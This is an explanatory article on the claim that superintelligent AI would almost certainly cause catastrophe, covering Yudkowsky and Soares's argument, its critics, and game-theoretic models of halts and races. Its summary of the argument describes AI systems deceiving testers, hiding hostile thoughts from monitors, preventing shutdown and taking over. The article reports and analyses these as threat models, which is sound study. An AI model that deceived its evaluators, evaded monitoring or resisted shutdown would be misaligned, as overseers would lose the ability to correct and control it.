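# How people and institutions respond to arguments that AI catastrophe is near certain

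## The claim that AI catastrophe is near certain

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it, though several companies say they intend to. A few writers argue that if any company succeeds with methods like today's, humanity will almost certainly die out or permanently lose control of its future. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares, its president. Their argument circulated on specialist forums for years before a large publisher published it for general readers in September 2025. People react to it very differently, partly because they are responding to different versions of the claim.

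Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Philosophers sometimes put this in terms of values, and Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* describes the problem as aligning AI systems with an appropriate set of them. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that matter. A badly aligned chatbot can do real harm, but its owner can switch it off, whereas a badly aligned superintelligence would, if the argument is right, prevent anyone from doing so. Older texts often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities, though many of them also apply it to systems well beyond that range.

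### How the argument runs

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (Yudkowsky, 2022) makes the case to insiders in forty-three numbered points, and Yudkowsky apologised for their poor organisation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) restates the case for general readers. The two works overlap enough that they can be summarised as one argument in five steps.

The argument starts with the claim that AI can surpass human thinking. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lays out the book's reasoning that nothing in physics confines thinking of human quality to brains, that companies stand to profit from surpassing it, and that AI capable of AI research would speed up further progress. In the List, Yudkowsky argues that human ability is not a natural limit either, and gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed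 all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

The next question is what such a system would want. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They set up billions of numbers and let an optimisation procedure adjust them until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Training for success also produces something that works like wanting, in the limited sense that a chess engine "wants" to win when it guards its queen and lays traps. But what the system wants need not match what it was trained for. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and it produced people who crave ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which training can correct, while a wrong goal may never be noticed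 if the system behaves well on the cases its trainers try. He therefore expects competence to carry over into unfamiliar conditions much further than good intentions do.

Testing would not reveal the problem in time. Developers can only experiment safely on systems too weak to kill them, and must then rely on the results when they build one that could. A system capable of deceiving its testers may behave well because it has recognised the test. If developers penalise thoughts that a monitoring tool flags as hostile, they remove some hostile thoughts and teach the system to hide others. Engineers in most fields overcome such difficulties by failing repeatedly and learning from each failure. With AI, the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it, and Yudkowsky locates most of the danger in this "first critical try". The book compares this to launching a space probe whose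 defects appear only after launch.

A misaligned superintelligence would also win any conflict. It could think much faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use unforeseen technology. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. In the List, Yudkowsky imagines an AI emailing DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then persuading somebody to mix the products to create microscopic machines that replicate. He meant this as a lower bound on what the AI could do, since a human could already think of it.

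Finally, one careful developer cannot prevent catastrophe by building only weak, safe systems, because a competitor will build the dangerous one. Chips are widely available, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. In Yudkowsky's sketch, two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others have it too.

A five-step argument can make its conclusion nearly certain only if each step is nearly certain. If each step has a 99% probability, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 95% probability. At 80% per step, that falls to 33%, and at 65%, to about 12%. A person can therefore find every step more likely than not and still be far from certain of the conclusion. But the List also supports a similar calculation in favor of near certainty. Many of its points describe obstacles to alignment, and Yudkowsky considers some of them sufficient on their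 own to defeat whole families of proposals. If survival requires overcoming ten independent obstacles, with even odds at each, the chance of overcoming them all is about one in a thousand. This result depends heavily on the obstacles being independent, and one good idea might overcome several of them.

Kraus thinks the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually prevail, or what happens in the years before anyone builds one. Unlike evolution, AI development has many engineers who can pause the process, inspect the results and change the test. The book's takeover story, about a system named Sable, depends on its developers ignoring warning signs and skimping on security. Kraus also doubts that there is a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to kill everyone. Without that break, each generation of AI might help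 make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers may see a fault without being able to fix it, and that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus's objections reduce confidence in particular steps of the argument, but they do not make the risk small. Kraus agrees, and says even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

Critics also reject the conclusion for different reasons. *IABIED Book Review*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes people who doubt that intelligence confers such power, or that superintelligence will arrive at all, from optimists who expect it soon but think alignment is easy enough to manage. New evidence that alignment is difficult would weaken only the optimists' case.

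### Three claims under one name

The near-certainty claim in both works is conditional. If anyone builds superintelligence soon, with present methods and roughly the present understanding of AI, catastrophe is almost sure. Yudkowsky and Soares write that in that case "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and say that they are not exaggerating. In the same passage they call the situation "not hopeless", because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent it.

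Before the List proper begins, Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that alignment is impossible in principle, a stronger claim that some people have tried to prove. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice, he writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His analogy comes from neural networks. For decades researchers used sigmoid functions to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds, but these passed training signals badly through many layers. Researchers later adopted a far simpler function, max(x, 0), which worked much better. The missing ideas in alignment might be just as simple, but he thinks humanity lacks the century and the unlimited retries it would need to find them.

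He says he would accept a system that could do the necessary work with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he argues that current techniques are not on course to produce even that.

Fatalism is the belief that catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does. The book rejects it, but Yudkowsky has at times come close. Kraus recounts that on 1 April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" and called survival "unattainable". He also told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure includes a political forecast, because nobody can be 99.5% sure that a future AI will kill a particular man without being at least as sure that somebody will build that AI in his lifetime. If there were an even chance that governments would stop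 anyone from building it, the figure could not exceed 50%, however deadly the technology.

Some of the fatalism comes from readers rather than from the arguments. *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), written by someone who basically agreed with Yudkowsky, complained that people were treating "very dire" as "hopeless". They took the claim that alignment research had made little progress as advice to give up, when the original message was that this research still looked like the best chance of a good future.

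### Near certain, or merely likely enough to matter

Many people who worry about AI make none of these three claims. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of catastrophe within a decade at ">10%". Dale and Saad report that a growing number of AI researchers think continuing on the present course without solving alignment would pose "significant" catastrophic risks, including extinction. In 2022, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and AI researchers gave lower estimates, around 0.4% to 3%, for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Someone who puts the chance at 1% thinks catastrophe is possible, Hubinger thinks it has a sizeable probability, and Yudkowsky thinks it is near certain under the stated conditions, but all three could sign a petition that calls AI an extinction risk.

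That makes it hard to tell from endorsements how many people accept the argument. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online companion to the book, Soares argues against softening the message and lists favourable comments from former officials. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the US president on national security, says the book makes a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, says he is sceptical that AI is heading towards human extinction but thinks the proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration.

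In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects a reader who agrees with only a quarter of the book to finish it convinced that governments should be more cautious. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommend the book while being much less certain of its main premise. The reviewer thinks this is a mistake, because slightly different stories of how AI takes over call for substantially different research and policy. So a survey that finds people alarmed, or in favour of regulation, doesn't show that they believe catastrophe is near certain. To find that out, researchers would have to ask what people expect if somebody builds superintelligence, and separately whether they think anyone can prevent that.

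Yudkowsky dislikes the practice of giving one's probability of catastrophe as a single number, called p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his suggestion that people instead tell each other what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. That question is also better for studying reactions, because two people who both say 50% may disagree completely about what to do. One may be unsure how hard alignment is, while the other is sure alignment will fail and unsure whether governments will act.

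### What if it were true?

Grant Demaree (2021) stated the practical question most plainly, before the List and the book appeared. In *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, posted on 14 November 2021, he responded to a discussion in which Yudkowsky had called the situation "incredibly grim". Demaree declined to argue about whether Yudkowsky was right, and instead asked readers to pretend that everyone had seen satisfactory evidence for Yudkowsky's view and ask what they would do. The post now carries a notice that it predates ChatGPT and that Demaree no longer endorses it, so it is useful for how it frames the problem, not for his current views.

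He supposed that AGI is likely to arrive soon, that alignment is a hard problem that current research is nowhere close to solving, and that this will probably not change in time. He concluded that the first AGI anyone can build will be misaligned, but he thought this could be avoided by doing alignment research much faster or by delaying the deployment of AGI.

For the research, he offered a calculation using numbers he said he had made up. He assumed that the world spends $100 million a year on alignment and that the rate of progress grows with the square root of spending, so doubling the rate takes four times the money. Raising spending twentyfold, to $2 billion a year, would speed up progress by a factor of √20, or about 4.47, so five years would produce as much progress as about 22 years at the old rate. Those five years would cost $10 billion, compared with about $2.2 billion for the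 22 years.

Demaree called the spending figure a guess and the square-root rule a "wild guess", loosely based on Price's law, the observation that a small core of people produces half the work in a field. He thought the rule would hold only while there were plenty of talented people left to recruit. The result is sensitive to the choice of rule. If progress grew with the cube root of spending instead, the same money would produce fewer than 14 years' worth of progress in five years. Yudkowsky's List, published the following year, is more pessimistic than either rule would imply. He writes that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise and drown out what little progress there was. There is also some tension in the thought experiment, because a programme that solved alignment in time would make the second supposition false. Demaree said he would not rely on money alone.

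His case for delay rested on the state of the race. Many groups were trying to build powerful AI, none was far ahead, and all had similar amounts of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI) to within a factor of ten. Ideas spread quickly among researchers. Once one group could deploy AGI, others would soon be able to, each with strong commercial and political reasons to go first, and a single deployment would be enough for permanent catastrophe. He proposed five ways to slow things down:

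1. Persuade OpenAI, through people whom its leaders would take seriously.
2. Persuade the US government to tighten export controls, which would slow the whole field and make research harder to share, without needing an act of Congress.
3. Persuade leading researchers not to deploy misaligned AI. Nobody who truly believed it would destroy the world would go ahead, he reasoned, and he thought many of them persuadable within 2 to 50 years.
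4. Turn public opinion against AGI research, giving the subject the political prominence of climate change. Demaree called this a dangerous instrument that would make many people miserable, but he expected it to buy a good deal of time.
5. Commit the United States to enforcing norms on AGI research with the tools it uses against nuclear proliferation, from sanctions to war.

The proposals range from pacing, or deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it, to something near a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of superintelligence. All of them depend on persuasion. According to Demaree, even sanctions and war were unavailable in 2021 because the foreign policy community did not understand the threat, and somebody would have to explain it in that community's own terms.

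He did not know whether Yudkowsky's model was true, and he thought it urgent to find out. A false alarm would do a lot of harm, since most of the remedies he could think of were costly or destructive. If the model was true, capable people outside the field needed to be able to check the reasoning themselves as easily as possible. Four years later, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for such outsiders, hoping to get enough "key decision-makers and regular people" to take the danger seriously.

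## What belief in near-certain catastrophe gives decision-makers reason to do

Demaree asked what people should do if the pessimists are right about alignment, and the usual answer is a halt. Near certainty alone doesn't lead there. The argument needs four premises:

1. The near-certainty claim is true.
2. Catastrophe is so bad that a small chance of success cannot make up for it.
3. Holding back would make it less likely that anybody builds superintelligence.
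4. Enforcing a halt would do less harm than it prevents.

Someone can believe that AI catastrophe is near certain and still reject a halt, often because they expect somebody else to build superintelligence anyway. The argument for a halt also works at much lower probabilities than its best-known advocates use, so people can support one without believing that catastrophe is near certain.

### A single builder

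In a hypothetical world where one government controls all computing power, only that government can build superintelligence. It values never building at 0, success at 1 and catastrophe at −10. These values are invented to illustrate the reasoning. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the average value of building is (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. This is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 9%, and negative above that. A government with these values should refuse to build at a risk of 10%, just as it should at 95%.

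If catastrophe is D times as bad as success is good, the threshold for ruling out building is a risk of 1/(1 + D). At D = 99, a 1% risk is enough, while at D = 1 the risk has to reach 50%.

People disagree a lot about how bad catastrophe would be compared with how good success would be. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, suggests that success could outweigh catastrophe because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe. The reader adds that for an individual in power, getting superintelligence quickly might make the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. If success counts for ten times as much as catastrophe, the risk above which someone has reason to refuse to build rises to about 91%. A person with those values who puts the risk at 20% has reason to build. At 95% they would refuse,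 unless they came to value success more than 19 times as much as they feared catastrophe. People can have reason to refuse without being nearly certain of catastrophe, but near certainty gives that reason to people with a very wide range of values.

Delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk enough to outweigh the loss from waiting. For a government that will eventually build regardless, each percentage point of risk removed is worth 0.11. Waiting until the risk falls from 95% to 50% therefore gains 4.95, nine times the 0.55 gained by waiting until it falls from 10% to 5%. A government that is free to refuse would still refuse at 50%, because building is then worth −4.5, so the larger fall helps it only if further delay can bring the risk down much more. A fall from 10% to 5% raises the value of building from −0.1 to 0.45, so this government should wait for it if the loss from waiting is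 less than 0.45.

An average risk can also make waiting look less valuable than it is. Suppose ten years of research has a one-in-five chance of finding a method that cuts the risk to 1%, and otherwise leaves it at 95%. The average risk after ten years is about 76%, which sounds hopeless. But if the government can tell whether the research has succeeded, it will build only if it has, and waiting is worth about 0.18 before subtracting the drawbacks of delay. Yudkowsky's argument that tests on weak systems won't reveal the danger is partly an argument that the government could not tell whether the research had succeeded.

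If alignment is impossible, research cannot lower the risk, and decision-makers have reason to support a permanent ban. Delay would only postpone catastrophe, but the extra years would still matter to the people who live through them. A ban with a 2% chance of failing each year would last fifty years on average.

The analysis so far has assumed that refusing to build costs nothing, but a government that wants to stop others must pay for enforcement. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence without a halt, and a 40% chance with one. If the whole benefit of superintelligence is counted as 1, the halt is worth 3.78 before costs at a 95% risk of catastrophe, and 0.04 at a 10% risk. An enforcement programme that costs 1 would therefore be well worth it at 95%, but at 10% it would cost 25 times what the halt is worth. The difference between a sizeable risk and near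 certainty matters most for this decision. A 10% risk gives a government a reason not to build, but only a weak reason to impose heavy burdens on others, and no reason for the sanctions and wars at the extreme end of Demaree's list.

### Two rivals

No government controls all the world's chips, and many people think this defeats the argument for a halt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two people who hold this view, then argues against it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a state only months behind might never catch up and every party would be tempted to break out of the treaty. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, says nuclear deterrence offers no model, because a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas on the pessimists' view building AGI already amounts to using it. A state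 that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

Both are describing a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether AI development fits that description depends on the payoffs. Keep the earlier values and add a loss of 1 for a side whose rival builds a safe superintelligence first. Give two racers an even chance of winning, and assume for now that a second racer doesn't raise the risk. At a 95% risk of catastrophe, the average payoffs are as follows, with your own given first:

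| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You halt** | 0, 0 | −9.55, −9.45 |
| **You race** | −9.45, −9.55 | −9.5, −9.5 |

Both sides halting is stable, because a side that breaks the halt goes from 0 to −9.45. Both sides racing is also stable, because a side that stops while its rival continues goes from −9.5 to −9.55. Catastrophe is just as likely as before, and the side that stopped has given up its share of the 5% chance that things go well. This makes the race an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back only if it trusts the other to do so. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone.

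The post reaches the same result in general form. If your rival has halted, racing alone is the same gamble the single builder faced, so the halt is stable above the same threshold of risk. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk is enough to make the halt stable. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side loses while both halt. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if catastrophe were no worse than victory is good.

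Ash and Aschenbrenner are right when the risk is below the threshold. At a 5% risk, racing alone is worth 0.45, and a side that halts while its rival races does worse than if it had raced too. Both sides therefore race and get −0.5 each, when they could have had 0 by both halting. This is a problem for any halt meant to give researchers time, because as their work succeeds and the perceived risk falls from 95% towards 5%, the halt stops being in each side's interest before the risk is gone. A plan for ending the halt would have to deal with this.

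### How much trust a halt needs

In an assurance game, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, halting is the better choice if the chance that the rival halts is above (1 − p)/(10p). The threshold is higher if losing the race would itself be a disaster, so the table also shows the case where losing is as bad as catastrophe.

| Risk of catastrophe | Confidence needed if losing costs 1 | Confidence needed if losing costs 10 |
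|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 15% | 57% | 88% |
| 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 3% |

Even a government that sees defeat as equal to extinction does better to halt at a 95% risk of catastrophe if there is a one-in-thirty chance that its rival will halt too. At a 10% risk, it would need to be almost sure that its rival would halt. Near certainty of catastrophe therefore makes a halt much easier to achieve, provided that both sides believe in it.

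Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar point in *The Manhattan Trap* about verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement comply. The further apart the good and bad outcomes are, the less confidence each side needs that the other is complying, so checks can be far from perfect and still work. A promise to halt if the other side does can also help because neither side gains by breaking it, though it would help very little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does gain.

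Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that races to build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. In it, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. It therefore builds, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. Not everyone would consider domination as bad as extinction. They recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, said he would sooner accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind. Even if the United States kept its values, an agreement that brought the chance of China building a superintelligence below 10% would reverse its decision.

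Katzke and Futerman mainly object that the assumption that justifies racing also makes it dangerous. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage. But that prospect gives a rival reason to attack the data centres before the project finishes, and losing control of a system able to defeat any army would be disastrous. Even a successful project would give a few people enormous power over their own country. The table omits these dangers, which lower the threshold for refusing to race. If racing adds a one-in-ten chance of a war counted as a loss of 5, the threshold falls from 9% to about 4.5%.

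Other models suggest that the result doesn't depend on one choice of payoffs. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) compare careful development with a faster kind that neglects safety. They find that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speeding up exceeds the shared harm from the added danger, and a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes when it doesn't. Suppose a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a hasty one, and coming first is worth 2 more than coming second. Speeding up against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of winning from one half to three quarters, a gain worth 0.5, so mutual caution is stable if the shared harm is greater than 0.5. In a version played over many rounds, caution is easier to sustain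 when it brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that a moratorium can serve a state's interest even if its rival races. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk and pausing carries none. Their formulas give three ranges for two equally capable states competing for a winner-take-all prize, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot. Racing is the only stable outcome if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game, in which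 each should pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each should pause whatever the other does. A harm of 10 times the value of winning is just above that threshold.

Their result is more favourable to pausing than the table above, where the required confidence at the same risk is 57%, because a state that pauses in their model can still win. It has about an 18% chance of winning safely against an equally capable state that races. A pause of this kind is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt, so the model mostly supports pacing. They also find that a lagging state that doesn't fear catastrophe enough may race even when the leader has paused. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

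### When a second racer adds to the danger

The table assumed that two racers are no more dangerous than one. That is right if the remaining 5% chance of success reflects doubt about some general fact, such as whether alignment turns out to be easy, because then both projects will succeed or both will fail. But if each project has its own independent chance of disaster, and one disaster is enough for catastrophe, a second racer raises the risk from 95% to 99.75%. If the rival races, racing too is then worth −9.975, while halting is worth −9.55. Halting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so a decision-maker doesn't need to trust the rival to halt as well.

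If a single project carries a 95% risk of catastrophe, a second racer only has to push the total risk above 95.5% for halting to become the best choice for each side alone. If the projects' risks are fully independent, this happens whenever a single project's risk is above 10%.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds the same pattern for the decision to start a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. He sets the benefit to whoever starts the process at 1 and varies the expected damage, which both sides suffer. If the damage from two projects adds up, an expected damage of 3/4 per project gives a prisoner's dilemma, and at 3/2 starting the process is a mistake whatever the other side does. If two projects do no more damage than one, 3/2 gives a stag hunt. He thinks the combined damage probably falls between these two extremes.

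Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights a candle and the house is flammable, everything burns, so the other may as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer finds it odd that both would light candles, since leaving them unlit is the natural default. His best explanation is habit. The tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles, then the shops started selling only very large ones, and each tenant still expects the other to carry on. AI companies and governments have likewise become used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous systems. On this account, the race continues because each side expects the others to continue, and expectations are easier to change than payoffs.

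Some of these conclusions depend heavily on the invented numbers. The 9% threshold follows directly from assuming that catastrophe is ten times as bad as success is good, and the amount of trust a halt needs also depends on how much a government fears losing. At 95% risk, mutual restraint is stable under almost any plausible values. Mutual racing is also stable, but only because the second racer is assumed to add almost nothing to the danger.

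All the calculations also assume that the two governments agree about the risk. If you put it at 95% and your rival puts it at 5%, the rival will race whatever you do. Racing too would improve your position by 0.05, while persuading the rival to halt with you would improve it by about 9.5. A government that accepted the near-certainty claim would therefore have far more reason to try to convince its rival than to try to beat it.

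### Many builders

When there are more than two potential builders, a halt can fail even if nearly all of them judge the danger correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want only the common good, and where any member can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group, because the member who most underestimates the harm can take it alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

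Suppose ten organisations can build superintelligence, and each has an independent 5% chance of judging the risk acceptable and going ahead. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty organisations, it is about 64%. To lower the chance to 5% with ten organisations, each would need only about a 0.5% chance of going ahead. Reducing the number of capable organisations also helps. With three, each still at 5%, the chance is about 14%.

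The organisations' judgments are not really independent, because their staff read the same papers and move between the same companies. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance would be only 5%. But shared judgment helps only if it is correct, and if they all rely on the same misleading test, they will all go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position hold back from acting alone. *Unilateralist's curse*, an encyclopaedia entry from the effective altruism movement, suggests doing this through a group decision procedure, discussion before anyone acts, or a norm of deferring to the others. Its examples of the curse include leaks about weapons technology and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that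 history doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, but it has less force here, because a society can't learn from a lone dissenter's mistake if it doesn't survive it.

The same reasoning applies to people who believe in near-certain catastrophe and consider sabotage or violence to prevent it. If a thousand of them each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of concluding that some drastic act is justified, the chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 63%. A person who reaches it when nearly everyone with the same beliefs does not should suspect that they have misjudged.

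### Restraint through common knowledge

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. People often use common knowledge to coordinate with very little enforcement. Drivers stop at red lights partly because of fines, but a driver can cross safely on green only because everyone knows what the lights mean and expects the others to obey them. Money has value because people expect others to accept it. Most people would stay out of a tiger's cage and avoid eating unfamiliar mushrooms even without a law.

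Some people hope that developers could come to see building an uncontrollable AI as obviously dangerous to themselves. Developers would have to understand how a system could escape control, why alignment is hard and what would probably follow, and each would have to know that the others understood this too. They would also need common knowledge that prevention is possible. A developer who thinks AGI is inevitable will want to build it first, even though it makes no difference who builds a system that kills everyone. Psychologists use the term "response efficacy" for the belief that a proposed action would reduce a danger. Without that belief, even complete agreement about the danger would not produce restraint.

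The payoff table shows why private agreement isn't enough. Suppose two governments both put the risk at 95%, but each thinks the other puts it at 5%. Each expects the other to race, so each races, although both would have halted if they had known what the other thought. A credible public statement from either could change the outcome. *What if we just didn’t build AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes how everyone might privately agree that racing is unwise and still be caught in the race. Abraham and colleagues think the incentives will keep favouring speed until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

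Some precedents are encouraging. Governments have banned biological weapons, and fear of retaliation has so far prevented nuclear war. There are also clear failures, such as the response to climate change, where many governments and companies have ignored plenty of shared knowledge. A halt on superintelligence is a harder case than most because it fails if even one actor is both willing and able to build it, whereas traffic still works if a few drivers ignore red lights and money keeps its value if a few people refuse it. Common knowledge can reduce the number of people willing to build superintelligence, but probably not to zero, so advocates of this route also want governments to limit who is able to, for example by tracking specialised chips.

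Yudkowsky credits Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, with the warning that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling. In the assurance game, if each side thinks the other is too unlikely to halt, both race, and each side's prediction comes true. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 95% and count being beaten as a loss of 1, they race only when each thinks the other's chance of halting is below about half a percent. If they put the risk at 15%, they race when each thinks that chance is below 57%, so pessimism can much more easily lead people who consider the risk moderate to race.

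Some pessimists point out that governments failed to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even after a pandemic had killed millions. They expect AI to be even harder to restrict. But support for limits on AI among legislators has grown faster than many pessimists expected. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts the common assumption that coordination is extremely hard. She notes that four of the people who seem to have given in to the arms race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity, and asks what in practice makes it so difficult for them to stop. Four people can meet in one room, but any agreement among them would leave out everyone else who might build superintelligence later.

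### Whether anyone should use these probabilities

Every calculation so far starts from a probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They accept that forecasting AI catastrophe may be worthwhile as an academic exercise. But they think a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that none of the available estimates is an adequate justification. Some of their reasons count more strongly against the near-certainty claim than others.

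Narayanan and Kapoor begin with past experience. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of many similar drivers. No earlier event resembles extinction by AI, and we can't learn from the proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, whether humans would lose control of a superintelligence. This is hard to dispute, but it undermines low estimates as much as high ones. A reader of the essay made a similar point, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

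Nobody has a theory for calculating the risk, either. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids by observing small ones and applying physics, but progress in AI and its governance follows no such laws. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was small, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no basis for restricting developers, but one could equally conclude that developers have no basis for claiming the risk is below 9%, or any other threshold. Conitzer takes roughly the latter view, arguing that nobody can assert that self-improving AI is safe until its risks are understood.

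The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and better forecasts would not settle that disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want to limit freedom, which is a normal principle in a liberal democracy. People who want a halt reply that it falls on developers, because developers are imposing a danger on everyone else without their consent.

Without data or theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a late 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Estimates near the top of that expert range were at least 100 times those near the bottom of the superforecasters' range.

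Estimates that vary this widely rule out precise cost-benefit analysis, but to decide whether to build, a government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the threshold. At a threshold of 9%, the quarter of AI experts with the highest estimates put the risk too high to build, while nearly everyone else puts it low enough. At 1%, which corresponds to catastrophe being 99 times as bad as success is good, the median AI expert's estimate is also too high. This comparison probably understates the danger of building, because the forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, which includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by then.

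Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good record on other questions wouldn't justify trusting a forecaster on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. This is a strong argument against relying on a forecast of 1% when the truth might be one in a million. It matters less for someone whose threshold is 9%, who would build at either probability. It also doesn't support the claim that catastrophe is near certain, since no forecaster has a track record on anything like superintelligence.

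Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In parts of the AI safety community, giving a high number has become a way of showing commitment. Under one popular scoring rule, forecasters face an unlimited penalty if they call something impossible and it happens, which encourages them to err on the high side. These are good reasons to be wary of survey averages. But some biases lower the estimates, most obviously among people whose income depends on building AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and set them aside because of where they place the burden of proof.

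Their last objection is to how people use the numbers. If extinction counts as infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, then even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Even with finite stakes, a 1% chance of billions of deaths seems to justify drastic measures, though no method supports the 1% figure. The objection works well against anyone who argues for a halt because of a 0.01% risk. It doesn't apply to those who claim catastrophe is near certain, because they could assume catastrophe is only as bad as success is good and still conclude that nobody should build the AI. They do have to show that the risk is anywhere near 95%, and for that they depend on their chain of reasoning.

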